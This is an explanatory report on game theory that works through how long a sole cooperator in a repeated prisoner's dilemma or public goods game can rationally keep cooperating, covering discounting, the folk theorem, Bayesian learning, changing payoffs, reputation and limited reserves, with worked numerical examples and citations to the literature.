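# How long one player can keep cooperating at a cost while the others defect

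## The repeated game and the cost of cooperating alone

In game theory, a repeated game is one in which the same players face the same choice round after round and can see what the others did in earlier rounds. Economists and political scientists use such games to model dealings that last for years, such as price setting between two firms or arms spending by military rivals. Often each player can either give something up to benefit everyone (cooperate) or do what is better for itself and worse for the group (defect). Much of the theory concerns groups whose members all cooperate, and what keeps them doing so. A player who cooperates while all the others defect, called the sole cooperator, takes a loss in every round. It may accept the loss for a while in the hope that the others will join in, but it may reach a round, called its stopping point, when it does better to give up. Whether such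 a round exists depends on what the player can expect to gain later and on what changes while it waits.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The simplest model of the problem has two players and one round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed such games in 1950 as part of the RAND Corporation's work on game theory, and Albert Tucker supplied the story that gave the game its name. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a deal for confessing. Each gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both serve longer if both confess than if both stay silent.

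Four letters stand for one player's possible payoffs in a round. The numbers here are a common choice, but any others in the same order would give the same dilemma.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| The player cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| The player defects | T = 5 | P = 1 |

If the other player cooperates, a player gets 5 for defecting and 3 for cooperating. If the other player defects, a player gets 1 for defecting and 0 for cooperating. Defecting is better in both cases, so two players who each look after their own payoff get 1 each, when both could have had 3 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome where neither player can gain by changing only its own move.

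The sole cooperator is the player in the top right cell. Each round it stays there, it gets P − S = 1 less than it would by defecting too. It hopes to reach the top left cell, mutual cooperation, where it would get R − P = 2 more per round than under mutual defection. The calculations below all compare that loss with that possible gain.

### More than two players

For larger groups the usual model is the public goods game. Suppose four players hold 10 tokens each and can put any number of them into a common pot. The organiser doubles the pot and divides it equally among all four, whether or not they contributed. Each token put in therefore returns half a token to every player, including the one who gave it. If all four give everything, the pot grows from 40 to 80 and each player ends with 20. If nobody gives anything, each keeps 10. If one player gives 10 and the other three give nothing,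 the giver ends with 5 and the others with 15 each. The contribution raises the group's total from 40 tokens to 50 but leaves the giver 5 worse off.

*Public Goods* (Ledyard, 1993), a survey of laboratory research, describes a very similar experiment in which four students each get $5 and can contribute to a pot that is doubled and split equally among them. Purely self-interested players would give nothing, because each dollar returns only 50 cents to its giver. Groups in such experiments still generally contribute 40% to 60% of the maximum, so the payoffs alone don't determine what real people do.

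Most of the theory needs only two players, but in a larger group, winning over one other player may not be enough for a sole cooperator to gain. In the four-player example, if one of the three others also starts to give 10, the pot doubles to 40 and both givers end with 10, the same as if nobody had given. The original giver stops losing but doesn't recover earlier losses, and does better than under universal defection only when at least two of the other three give.

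### Repetition and patience

In a single round, a player who cooperates alone gets nothing in return. Over many rounds, cooperating may affect what the others do later, and its value then depends on how much the player cares about later rounds. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the present value of a payoff of 1 received next round. At δ = 0.95, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.95 now if it comes next round and about 0.90 if it comes the round after. A payoff of x in every round, starting with this one, is worth x/(1−δ), so at δ = 0.95 permanent mutual defection is worth 20 and permanent mutual cooperation is worth 60.

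The discount factor δ can also stand for the chance that the game continues for another round, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the mathematics hardly differs. A player with δ = 0.95 may be slightly impatient, or may think that each round has a 5% chance of being the last.

In a repeated game, a player chooses a strategy, which is a full plan for responding to anything that might happen. In his Nobel Prize lecture, *War and Peace*, Aumann (2005) describes equilibrium roughly as mutually optimal play, where each player's plan is its best choice given the others' plans. The grim strategy, which can support cooperation, is to cooperate until somebody defects and then defect forever. With the payoffs above, a player who defects against a grim opponent gets 5 once and then 1 in each later round, while a player who cooperates gets 3 in every round. Cooperating is therefore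 at least as good when δ is 0.5 or more. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, give a prisoner's dilemma with the same cut-off. When δ is below 0.5, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round, and cooperation becomes possible at 0.5.

This depends on the players not knowing in advance that any particular round will be the last. If they knew that round 20 was the last, both would defect in it, since no later round remains for reward or punishment. Their choices in round 19 could then have no effect on round 20, so both would defect in round 19 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Experimental subjects do not behave this way until the final few rounds, which suggests that the reasoning assumes more confidence in one another's rationality than people have.

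The threat behind an equilibrium must also be believable. In an example from Aumann's lecture, one player can punish the other's greed only by wiping out his own share as well, so after the greedy act it is not in his interest to keep punishing for ever. A sole cooperator in a prisoner's dilemma can make a believable threat, because its punishment is to stop cooperating, which raises its own payoff against a defector from 0 to 1. For the same reason, its rivals have reason to doubt that it will keep cooperating.

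### The guaranteed payoff and the folk theorem

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one player cannot cooperate forever while the other defects forever if both act in their own interest. A player who defects in every round gets at least P each time, since the payoff is P = 1 if the other defects and 5 if the other cooperates. A player who always cooperates while the other defects gets only S = 0 in every round. That player could do better by always defecting, so the arrangement is not an equilibrium.

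Fudenberg and Maskin make the point more generally. They define a player's average payoff as the discounted sum of its payoffs multiplied by (1−δ), so a payoff of 3 in every round averages 3. In any equilibrium of a one-shot or repeated game, a player's average payoff must be at least its minimax value, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the prisoner's dilemma that value is P. The argument does not apply to games in which a player's own benefit from cooperating exceeds its cost, because the player may then prefer to cooperate regardless of what the others do.

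The limit applies to a player's average payoff over the whole game, not to each round. A player can take 0 for a time and still average more than 1 if enough 3s follow. Under the folk theorem, the general result behind this, any feasible pattern of play can be an equilibrium if the players care enough about the future and each averages more than it could guarantee itself. Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, traces the theorem's name to its hazy origins. With three or more players, Fudenberg and Maskin add a technical condition that makes it possible to reward those who carry out a punishment.

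The theorem allows too many outcomes to be useful as a forecast. Among patient players, permanent mutual cooperation is an equilibrium, but so are permanent mutual defection and many mixtures of the two. Rasmusen concludes that it means little to say that a particular behaviour arises in equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game. For a sole cooperator, the theorem rules out permanent loss and allows temporary loss, but it does not specify how long the temporary loss can last.

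Some well-known strategies cooperate alone only very briefly. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies whatever the opponent did in the previous round. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Against an opponent that always defects, tit for tat cooperates alone for exactly one round, and so does the grim strategy. To justify cooperating alone for longer, a player needs some reason to think that the opponent will start cooperating later.

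### Waiting a known number of rounds

The calculations below are this report's own worked examples. They use the payoffs in the table above, and the baseline for every comparison is the simplest alternative, defecting now followed by permanent mutual defection.

Take first a player who knows when its rival will convert, that is, start to cooperate and go on doing so. The player cooperates alone for n rounds at S and then has R in every later round. Its average payoff is S(1−δⁿ) + Rδⁿ, where δⁿ is the share of the game's total weight that falls after the wait. The plan beats mutual defection, or at least equals it, if this average is no lower than P. Rearranging gives

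n ≤ ln[(P−S)/(R−S)] / ln δ.

With the payoffs here the fraction in square brackets is 1/3, so the player can keep waiting as long as the rounds after conversion carry at least a third of the total weight. At δ = 0.95 the limit is a little over 21 rounds. The plan is worth 20.4 with a wait of 21 rounds and 19.4 with a wait of 22, compared with 20 for defecting. At δ = 0.9 the limit is 10 rounds. The public goods game above happens to give the same limits if all three of the others join at once, because a sole giver loses 5 a round and full cooperation is worth 15 more than giving alone, which is again a ratio of one third. If only two of them ever join, the limit at δ = 0.95 drops from 21 rounds to 13.

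A plan like this can be an equilibrium, as the folk theorem allows. Suppose both players understand that one will cooperate alone for 21 rounds, that both will cooperate afterwards, and that any deviation leads to permanent mutual defection. At δ = 0.95, a rival who delays switching to cooperation by a round gets 5 in that round and 1 in every later round, worth 24 in total. Switching on time is worth 60, so the rival does. The sole cooperator has just enough reason to wait, because its average payoff is 1.02, compared with 1 under mutual defection. The rival averages about 4.3, so the benefits are very unequal.

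Once a player has started waiting, the advantage of finishing the wait over stopping grows every round. After 10 of the 21 rounds, continuing is worth about 34, against 20 for stopping. A player that was right to start therefore has no reason to quit halfway, unless it learns that the date was wrong. The formula limits which waits are worth starting, but it doesn't give a round at which a player already waiting should stop.

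### A constant chance of conversion

Players seldom know when conversion will happen. Suppose instead that each round of sole cooperation has the same chance q of bringing conversion, which takes effect in the next round. We call q the conversion chance and assume for now that the player knows it.

One more round of cooperating alone costs P − S = 1. If it works, the player gains R − P = 2 in every round from the next one on, and at δ = 0.95 that stream is worth 38 today. Paying 1 for a chance q of winning 38 is worthwhile if q is at least 1/38, or about 2.6%. In general the condition is

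q ≥ (1−δ)(P−S) / [δ(R−P)].

Patience has a large effect on both limits:

| Discount factor δ | Longest known wait worth starting | Smallest conversion chance worth paying for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 round | 50% a round |
| 0.8 | 4 rounds | 12.5% a round |
| 0.9 | 10 rounds | 5.6% a round |
| 0.95 | 21 rounds | 2.6% a round |
| 0.99 | 109 rounds | 0.5% a round |

A patient player can rationally accept a longer average wait for conversion when the date is random than when it is fixed. A conversion chance of 2.6% per round implies an average wait of 38 rounds, while the limit for a known wait is 21 rounds. The difference arises because a random date sometimes brings conversion early, and with discounting, early gains count for much more than late ones.

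Unless q is exactly at the threshold, the player should either defect from the start or keep cooperating until conversion. After each round without conversion, the player faces the same payoffs and the same chance of conversion as before. Rasmusen similarly observes that a game with a constant probability of ending looks exactly as it did at the start, however long it has lasted. If q is 5% and δ = 0.95, cooperating alone until conversion is worth about 29, against 20 for defecting. There is roughly an 8% chance that 50 rounds pass without conversion, but the comparison in round 51 is still 29 against 20. If q is 1%, cooperating alone is worth under 10 from the first round, so the player should not begin.

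The player in the example knows q for certain, so 50 failures in a row should not change its decision. Without that certainty, most people would reasonably suspect by then that the chance was never 5%. The example also takes q as given, which fits awkwardly with the rival's motives. A rival facing a sole cooperator gets 5 a round and would get 3 after converting. If it is sure that the cooperator will never stop, the payoffs give it no reason to convert, so the chance of conversion would have to come from elsewhere, such as a change of leadership. A sole cooperator that wants to influence its rival through the game itself has to leave open the possibility that it will quit.

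### What has to change before a player should stop

The case for continuing gets stronger over time if the date is known, and stays the same if the chance is constant. A player that was right to start therefore has reason to stop only if at least one of four things changes for the worse.

The player may grow less hopeful with each round that fails to convert the others. Malueg and Tsutsui (1997), in *Dynamic R&D Competition with Learning*, model firms in a research race whose difficulty they do not know, and find that the firms grow more pessimistic as time passes, cut their spending and may drop out. The player may also exhaust its reserve, which is the money, market share or other stock that covers its losses. This is called ruin, and it takes the player out of the game however good its prospects were. The payoffs may change, so that the player loses more by cooperating alone or would gain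 less from mutual cooperation. Finally, the player may fall behind its rivals, because in every round when it alone cooperates, the defector collects 5 and it collects 0. This gap does no harm in the model above, but it can do a great deal of harm where a player's future earnings or survival depend on its position relative to the others.

These four do not include the sum of past losses, although that is the explanation that comes to mind most readily. After 50 rounds of cooperating alone, the player in the example has lost 50 in payoffs whether it continues or stops, so the loss cancels out of the comparison. Economists call this a sunk cost. In their study of how people respond to sunk costs, Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who expected that nobody in their right mind would halt a plant once a million tons of steel and concrete were in the ground. They call that reasoning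 irrational, however compelling it may seem, because past spending has no bearing on whether the next dollar is worth spending.

Sunk costs can make people more or less willing to continue. In *Mnemonomics*, Baliga and Ely cite the Concorde airliner, in which France and Britain kept investing after it was known to be unprofitable, and a survey of petroleum geologists in which past costs had the opposite effect. We therefore can't predict from psychology alone whether a long record of losses would lead a sole cooperator to persist or to quit.

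There are also sound reasons to take past losses into account. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that it is often rational to let sunk costs affect a decision because of the information they carry, because of reputation, or because money and time are limited. The first and last of these reasons closely fit the sole cooperator. If the rival has not converted in fifty rounds, that is evidence about the conversion chance, and the losses from those rounds have also drawn down the reserve. Suppose two players have each lost 50. A player who still has good grounds for putting q at 5%, and has funds for hundreds more rounds, should go on, while one who is now convinced that q is below 2.6% should stop. So when a government or a company gives up after a long and expensive spell of cooperating alone, the size of its losses does not by itself explain the decision.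 An explanation has to show that the losses changed what it believed, what it could still afford or where it stood against its rivals, or else that the people in charge reacted to the sunk cost itself.

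## Waiting for a rival to join in

A player that does not know its conversion chance has to estimate it from the rival's behaviour, and each failed round is a reason to lower the estimate. The number of failures it should accept depends on its initial estimate and on how quickly a rival that can be won over would probably respond.

### Learning from failed rounds

Suppose some rivals are convertible, and each round of sole cooperation has a 20% chance of converting one, while other rivals always defect. The sole cooperator cannot tell which kind it faces and initially considers the two equally likely. With the same payoffs as before and δ = 0.95, one more round of cooperation lowers its payoff by 1 and conversion is worth 38, so it should continue as long as the chance of converting the rival in that round, allowing for both kinds, is at least 2.6%.

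In the first round that chance is half of 20%, or 10%. To see what a failure does to it, imagine 100 such rivals. Fifty can never convert. Of the other fifty, ten convert in the first round and forty do not. Among the ninety that are still defecting, forty are convertible, so the player's belief should fall from 50% to about 44%. In general, a belief b becomes

b′ = 0.8b / (0.8b + 1 − b)

after a failure. The odds are easier to follow: they start at 1 to 1, and every failure multiplies them by 0.8.

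| Failed rounds so far | Belief that the rival is convertible | Conversion chance next round | Expected net gain from one more round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 2.80 |
| 3 | 34% | 6.8% | 1.57 |
| 6 | 21% | 4.2% | 0.58 |
| 8 | 14% | 2.9% | 0.09 |
| 9 | 12% | 2.4% | −0.10 |

After eight failures a ninth attempt is still just worth making, but after nine failures a tenth is not, so the player cooperates alone for nine rounds and then stops. Further failures can only lower the belief, so if the next attempt is not worth making, no later one will be either. Mathematicians call a problem with this property monotone, and *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* explains that the best rule is then to look one stage ahead, comparing only one more round with stopping.

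A player that knew its conversion chance to be 10% in every round would never stop cooperating. The learning player faces the same 10% in the first round but gives up after the ninth, only because each failure lowers its estimate of the chance that the rival is convertible. When it stops, it still puts that chance at 12%, and a convertible rival has a 13% chance of holding out through nine rounds.

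How long the player should keep cooperating depends heavily on the assumptions. A player that starts 80% confident that its rival can be converted continues for fifteen rounds, while one that starts at 20% continues for only three. With a starting belief of 50%, the limit is five rounds at δ = 0.9 and seventeen at δ = 0.99. Slower conversion lengthens the wait, but only up to a point. If a convertible rival has a 50% chance of converting each round, the player stops after five failures, because such a rival would probably have converted by then. At 10%, the player waits for ten rounds. At 5%, it should not start at all, because the overall chance of conversion in the first round is 2.5%, just below the threshold.

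Economists call this kind of choice a bandit problem, after the slot machine. Someone chooses repeatedly between a safe option and a risky one of unknown quality, and can learn about the risky one only by trying it in place of the safe one. Keller, Rady and Cripps (2005), in *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits*, analysed a version with several players who learn from one another's attempts, and found that each leaves too much of the trying to the others. Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, tested a similar problem experimentally. Their subjects tried the risky option less as failures accumulated, as the rule predicts, but switched back and forth more than a simple cut-off would allow. Hoelzemann and Klein also describe earlier work in which people facing the problem alone explored less than the theory recommends, and other work in which people's choices best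 fitted a rule of giving up after a fixed number of consecutive failures, as a nine-round limit does. If real sole cooperators behave like these subjects, they probably stop somewhat earlier than the calculation implies.

### Losses and rewards that change

A player may also stop because the payoffs have changed, even if its beliefs haven't. Suppose the chance of converting the rival is known to be 10% in every round, so one more attempt is always worth 3.8 (10% of 38). The loss from cooperating alone starts at 1 and grows by 8% a round, perhaps because the defector keeps finding better ways to exploit the cooperator. In round 18 the loss is 3.70, so the attempt is still worth making. In round 19 it would be 4.00, so the player stops after eighteen rounds. The total of about 37 it has lost by then doesn't affect the decision.

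If the gain from mutual cooperation also grows, by 2% a round, the player stops after thirty-three rounds instead of eighteen. If the gain shrinks by 2% a round, the player stops after eleven. Even with the loss fixed at 1, a gain that shrinks by 2% a round makes the player stop after fifty rounds. Worsening payoffs and falling hopes together make the player stop sooner than either would alone. The learning player of the previous example would have waited nine rounds, but waits only six if its loss grows by 8% a round.

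A growing reward does not help if the cost of cooperating grows faster. In *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, Stewart and Plotkin (2014) show how this can make cooperation collapse in an evolving population. In their main model, a cooperator pays a cost C to give its partner a benefit B, so mutual cooperation is worth B − C to each. Players are more likely to copy those with higher payoffs. Copying spreads both strategies and mutations that alter B and C, and any mutation that raises B also raises C.

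Stewart and Plotkin start their simulated populations of 100 players at B = 3 and C = 1, and in one set of runs B rises by 1.25 for each increase of 1 in C. Cooperators do well at first, and mutations that increase B − C spread among them. But whether cooperation survives depends on the ratio of B to C, which falls as C rises. By the time C reaches 9 and B reaches 13, the reward for mutual cooperation has doubled from 2 to 4, but the ratio has dropped from 3 to about 1.4. Eventually defectors take over, and the average payoff often declines even though the potential reward keeps rising.

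Strategies in this model spread or die out by copying, so no player decides when to stop. But the same numbers can be used to work out when a single player should. At δ = 0.95, a sole cooperator with B = 3 and C = 1 needs a conversion chance of 2.6% to justify another round. At B = 13 and C = 9, the required chance is 11.8%. As B and C rise from the first pair of values to the second, a player with a steady 10% chance should start out cooperating but later stop, even though the prize doubles.

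The collapse of cooperation depends on how benefit and cost are linked. When Stewart and Plotkin let the benefit rise and held the cost fixed, cooperation remained stable. Other models of changing games are more favourable to cooperation. In *Evolutionary dynamics with game transitions* (2019), Su, McAvoy and colleagues let the game that players face next depend on how they acted before, and found that this can greatly lower the benefit-to-cost ratio that cooperation needs to evolve. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Variable Games in Structured Populations* (2026) also finds more cooperation on networks when the game varies than when it stays fixed. The stopping point therefore depends on whether the loss is growing relative to the reward, not just on whether payoffs are changing.

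### Holding on through a bad spell

Prospects often fluctuate, rather than only getting worse as they do in the examples so far. A player that quits during a bad spell may find it hard to come back, because it may have dismissed the people who did the work or lost the trust of those who were thinking of joining.

Suppose the player with a steady 10% conversion chance now faces a loss that has jumped to 5 a round. Considering one round alone, it should quit, because it would lose 5 for an attempt worth 3.8. But suppose the loss has an even chance of dropping back to 1 next round and staying there, and otherwise stays at 5. With a loss of 1, cooperating is worth about 19 more than defecting, and quitting for good gives that up. Holding on for a round means a net loss of 1.2 but preserves an opportunity worth about 8.3 today, so the player should hold on. A 7.3% chance of recovery would be enough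 to justify it.

If returning to cooperation carried no penalty, the player would do better to defect during the bad round and cooperate again when the loss fell. With these numbers, cooperating through the bad round is better only if the penalty for returning is more than about 4.5.

Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, uses this kind of reasoning to explain why firms stay in business through long periods of operating losses. Prices can fall well below average variable cost (the running cost per unit of output) without driving them out. Closing is like exercising a financial option, because the firm gives up the right to wait for better news. *Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* finds that the range of conditions in which a firm stays as it is, in or out of the market, tends to widen as the sunk cost of entry increases, and that established firms become more likely to leave when shocks last longer.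 This fits the example, where the player holds on because the bad spell may be short.

Past spending can also be a good reason to continue, because a firm that paid a lot to enter a market would probably have to pay a lot to enter it again. Someone watching the firm absorb losses might conclude that it can't let go of the money already spent, when it is avoiding a future expense. The two motives can be distinguished if re-entry becomes cheap, because a firm concerned with future costs would then leave sooner.

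The conclusion does not hold for every kind of project. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, studied a firm whose research might fail and whose market might change. Such a firm may abandon its project quickly as profitability declines, sometimes while it still expects a positive profit. A sole cooperator resembles that firm in that it too gives something up every round for an uncertain breakthrough. The option to wait is therefore a reason to look beyond the current round, but it doesn't by itself show that a player should persist.

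### Temporary temptation

Fluctuating payoffs affect the rival as well. Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, consider firms that keep prices high by tacit agreement. With N firms, any one can cut its price slightly, take the whole market and earn about N times its usual profit for one period. The agreement then collapses, and the firm loses its share of future profits. Because the model assumes that each period's demand is independent of the last, a boom raises the immediate gain from cheating but not the future loss, which depends on average demand. Cheating therefore becomes more attractive in a boom, and firms that can see one coming lower their prices just enough to remove the temptation. If they could choose only between the monopoly price and the competitive price, cooperation would fail completely whenever demand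 was high enough.

In the prisoner's dilemma, too, cooperation that holds in ordinary rounds can break down in a round with unusually high payoffs. At δ = 0.6, a player that defects against a grim opponent gains 2 immediately and loses future cooperation worth 3. If all payoffs in a single round are multiplied by more than 1.5, the immediate gain exceeds 3 while the future loss is unchanged, so the player defects.

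A sole cooperator should therefore learn less from a failure during a boom. Suppose a convertible rival has only a 5% chance of converting in a boom, instead of 20%. One failure should then lower the cooperator's belief that its rival is convertible from 50% to about 49%, not to 44%. A player that treats failures in boom years like any others will give up too early. The argument is weaker if good times tend to last, because the future rewards of cooperating then rise along with the temptation to defect.

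Evidence for the original theory is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner point to price wars among American railroads in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s, both during periods of high demand, and to cement prices, which tended to fall when the economy was strong. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, which examines prices and profit margins across manufacturing industries, found little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions. But it found that prices in high-margin industries moved more strongly against the business cycle, as the model predicts.

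### Why endurance can remove the reason to convert

All these calculations assume that the conversion chance doesn't depend on the player's patience. The main objection to waiting is that a rival who watches the player and thinks ahead can respond to that patience. If the player is sure to cooperate forever, the rival does best to keep defecting, which earns it 5 a round instead of 3. Each further round of cooperation makes the rival surer that the player will never stop, which weakens whatever reason it had to change.

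If the cooperator might quit, the rival again has a reason to start cooperating. Suppose the cooperator gives up for good with probability h after each round of defection. A rival that converts at once gets 3 a round, worth 60 at δ = 0.95. If it defects for one more round and then converts, it gains an extra 2 now but risks, with probability h, permanent mutual defection from the next round on, worth 20. The expected loss from that risk is 38h, so the rival converts immediately if h is at least about 5.3%, but never converts if the cooperator is certain to stay.

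Announcing a fixed deadline works less well. If the rival knows that the cooperator will wait exactly nine rounds, it does best to defect for eight and convert in the ninth. The cooperator then learns nothing from the first eight defections, because convertible and unconvertible rivals behave identically until the deadline. The steady 20% chance in the learning example therefore suits a rival whose conversion depends on outside events much better than a calculating one. The rival also has to believe the threat. It can easily believe that the cooperator will stop, but it may doubt that the cooperator would refuse a later offer of cooperation, since refusing would hurt both sides. A rival that expects forgiveness can wait past the deadline too.

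Evolutionary models show a similar pattern. In *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026), a costly signal spreads when it leads others to cooperate. Its success then attracts players who exploit its senders, and the signal stops working. *Inferring to C or not to C* (2023) pits a player that updates its beliefs about its opponent against opponents that react to the previous move. Being slightly less generous than those beliefs suggest protects the player against a wider range of opponents, but more generosity works better when mutual cooperation brings a large benefit relative to its cost. Under the same condition, even a small chance of converting the rival is enough to justify waiting.

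The objection is strongest when the rival knows the payoffs and cares only about its own. Experiments suggest that some people respond to steady contributors. A rival may also be unsure whether cooperating would benefit it, and another player's persistence can then be evidence that it would. *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2026) studies two players who see each other's choices but not each other's results. When one keeps trying the risky option, the other suspects that it has already succeeded and becomes more willing to try. Both therefore go on for at least as long as they would if results were public, though without a success they must eventually stop. A sole cooperator can benefit in this way only if the rival thinks the cooperator's persistence might be a sign of private success, so losses that everyone can see would not persuade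 the rival.

### A reputation for retaliation

A more general reply to the objection, from reputation theory, is that a rival may cooperate because it isn't sure what kind of player it faces. The classic result is in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982). The game has a known last round, so two players who are certain of each other's self-interest would defect throughout. Kreps and colleagues then assume that the column player thinks there is a slight chance that the row player can only play tit for tat.

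An ordinary row player now has a reason to imitate tit for tat. If it makes a move that tit for tat would not, both players know it is ordinary and defect for the rest of the game. The column player also has a reason to cooperate. If the row player is committed to tit for tat, the column player gains from cooperating in every remaining round. If not, the column player loses one round before it starts defecting too. When many rounds remain, the possible gain is much larger than that loss. *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* (Rasmusen, 2005) illustrates this with 10,001 rounds and a 1% chance that the other player follows the grim strategy. Even if that player would otherwise defect every time, starting with cooperation has an expected payoff of about 495, compared with 0.1 for always defecting.

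Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds with any defection stays below a limit that depends on the size of the doubt, not the length of the game. They also show that the ordinary row player is certain to imitate tit for tat while more than a certain number of rounds remain. For the payoffs used here, that number is 62 if the doubt is 10% and 602 if it is 1%. These figures are conservative, so imitation may continue much closer to the end. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the model directly in the laboratory and found that it appeared to predict behaviour well.

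This does not justify cooperating alone for long, because the player worth imitating retaliates. Tit for tat cooperates alone for one round and then defects. In the 1982 model, a player that keeps cooperating after its rival defects shows that it is not the tit-for-tat type, and both players then defect until the end. The player that cooperates alone for nine rounds would lose its reputation in the second of them.

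Kreps and colleagues also consider doubt about a player's payoffs in each round, such as whether it enjoys mutual cooperation. If only one player's payoffs are in doubt, and everyone knows that the other prefers to exploit a cooperator, the only equilibrium is defection throughout. A reputation for liking cooperation therefore does not help against such a rival. If each side thinks the other might enjoy cooperating, cooperation can last until near the end, but it is not guaranteed to.

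A player could in principle have a reputation for limited patience, such as tolerating nine rounds of defection and then defecting permanently. Rasmusen cites a theorem of Fudenberg and Maskin showing that, if the game is long enough, a modeller who can choose the unusual type of player can support almost any average payoffs above the guaranteed minimum. The reputation argument therefore needs independent evidence about which types a rival considers possible. Even a rival that believed in the nine-round type would have a strong incentive to defect for most of those nine rounds.

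Players in these models quit by defecting in turn. If they can leave the game instead, this can weaken defectors, who need someone to exploit. In the population model of *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation* (2020), even a tiny payoff for opting out makes universal defection unstable. Cooperation may not follow, because a population where everyone opts out can be stable. Full cooperation can also be stable if players are likely enough to know each other's reputations.

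The prospect that the game will end is much less helpful to a player trying to build a reputation. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* studies a long-lived player who faces a series of short-lived ones, where their actions affect the chance that the game ends permanently, as when a new competitor drives an established firm out of its market. In standard models, a sufficiently patient player can nearly always benefit from a reputation because it has time to teach the others what to expect. When exit is possible, the game may end before the others have learned, and future rewards are worth less because they may never arrive. A reputation can then be useless even to a very patient player. It still helps if the future remains valuable enough after allowing for exit, and if the others believe from the start that the player will protect its reputation whenever it has reason to.

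The loss of future value alone can shorten a wait. If the game in the learning example has a 5% chance of ending after each round, and nobody receives anything once it ends, the conversion chance needed to continue rises from 2.6% to 5.4%. The player then stops after five failed rounds instead of nine.

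## When the cooperator's reserves run out

A player can run out of reserves while it still has good reason to cooperate. Suppose it needs an income of 1 a round. Mutual defection brings in exactly that, but cooperating alone brings in nothing, so the player has to take 1 from its reserve each round. A reserve of 6 lasts six rounds, but the learning player in the earlier example, with the same loss, had reason to continue for nine. The reserve might be a firm's cash or a government's revenue. Saudi Arabia's revenue fell steeply during its oil cuts of the early 1980s.

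### The last unit of the reserve

After its sixth failure, the learning player would still gain on average from a seventh attempt. Funds for all nine rounds would have raised its overall chance of success from 37% to 43%. The shortage matters little to this player because its estimate of the chance of conversion was already falling. It matters more to a player with a steady 10% chance of conversion in each round. With unlimited funds, cooperating until conversion is worth about 19 more to that player than defecting, but with funds for six rounds it is worth only about 12 more. The player would need a reserve of 29 to have a 95% chance of reaching conversion before the money ran out.

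These figures assume that a player with an empty reserve can go back to defecting. If an empty reserve means ruin, the player should stop cooperating while it still has 1 unit left. After five failures, the learning player can defect for good, which is worth 20, or use its last unit for a 4.9% chance of mutual cooperation. Mutual cooperation from the next round on is worth 57, so the gamble is worth only 2.8 on average. A 2.6% chance is enough to justify another round while the player has more than 1 unit left, but risking the last unit would require a chance of about 35%.

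If someone gave the learning player another 3 after the sixth round, it would go on to the ninth. So if a player stopped for lack of funds, more funds should have kept it going. By the player's own estimates, the extra rounds are worth slightly more than they cost, so a lender who accepted those estimates could expect to profit. But Wiseman (2016) points out in *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* that lenders often ration credit to firms with little wealth of their own. A firm's credit also depends on its prospects, which themselves depend on its credit when a rival might ruin it. Beviá, Corchón and Yasuda (2015) leave this circularity as an open problem in *Oligopolistic Equilibrium and Financial Constraints*.

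### A rival that knows the reserve

A rival that can see the reserve can work out when it will run out. Suppose the cooperator will use up its whole reserve and then leave the game. In the sixth round, the rival can start cooperating and get 3 a round from then on, which is worth 60. Or it can defect, get 5 now, and then earn whatever it can on its own. If it can earn more than about 2.9 a round alone, it does best to let the cooperator fail. If it would earn less, it should start cooperating in the sixth round and no sooner, as with an announced deadline. In a market, a firm can often earn much more than 2.9 a round alone. For example, if two firms share a monopoly profit and get 3 each, a sole survivor would get 6 a round.

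Beviá and colleagues describe a model by Kawakami and Yoshida that is similar to this example. In the model, a firm has to leave the market once its rival has defected for a certain number of periods, however the firm itself plays. When one firm can hold out longer than the other and both care enough about the future, predation (an attempt to drive a competitor out) always occurs.

A known limit on reserves may stop a player from starting at all. An incumbent has every reason to keep fighting an entrant that is one round from ruin. An entrant two rounds from ruin can therefore expect to be one round from it soon, and the same reasoning extends back to the first round. In *Financially Constrained Entry in a Game with Incomplete Information*, Benoit (1984) recalls his earlier model of a monopolist and an entrant with limited funds, where the entrant never enters in the only equilibrium with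 believable threats. He then changes the model so that the monopolist suspects the entrant is committed to fighting until its money is gone. The entrant now sometimes enters, and in the price wars that may follow, the monopolist sometimes drives it out and sometimes gives up.

Hiding the size of the reserve can help too. In *Collusion and Predation Under the Condition of Stochastic Bankruptcy*, Kawakami (2010) finds that firms unsure of each other's financial limits may keep prices low for some periods and then switch to high, collusive ones. A rival that doesn't know how long a sole cooperator can last may start cooperating to keep it from quitting. If the reserve is public, the rival faces no such risk until the last round. But secrecy works only on a rival that would be worse off if the cooperator left, and one that would rather have the market to itself will keep defecting.

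### Ruin by bad luck

Many cooperators have other income that covers the cost of cooperating on average, though not in every round. Suppose income minus cost averages m a round, with volatility s (the standard deviation of one round's result), and the reserve is W. If m is positive and the reserve drifts as a continuous random walk, the probability that it ever reaches zero is

exp(−2mW/s²).

For m = 0.1, s = 1 and W = 6 this is about 30%.

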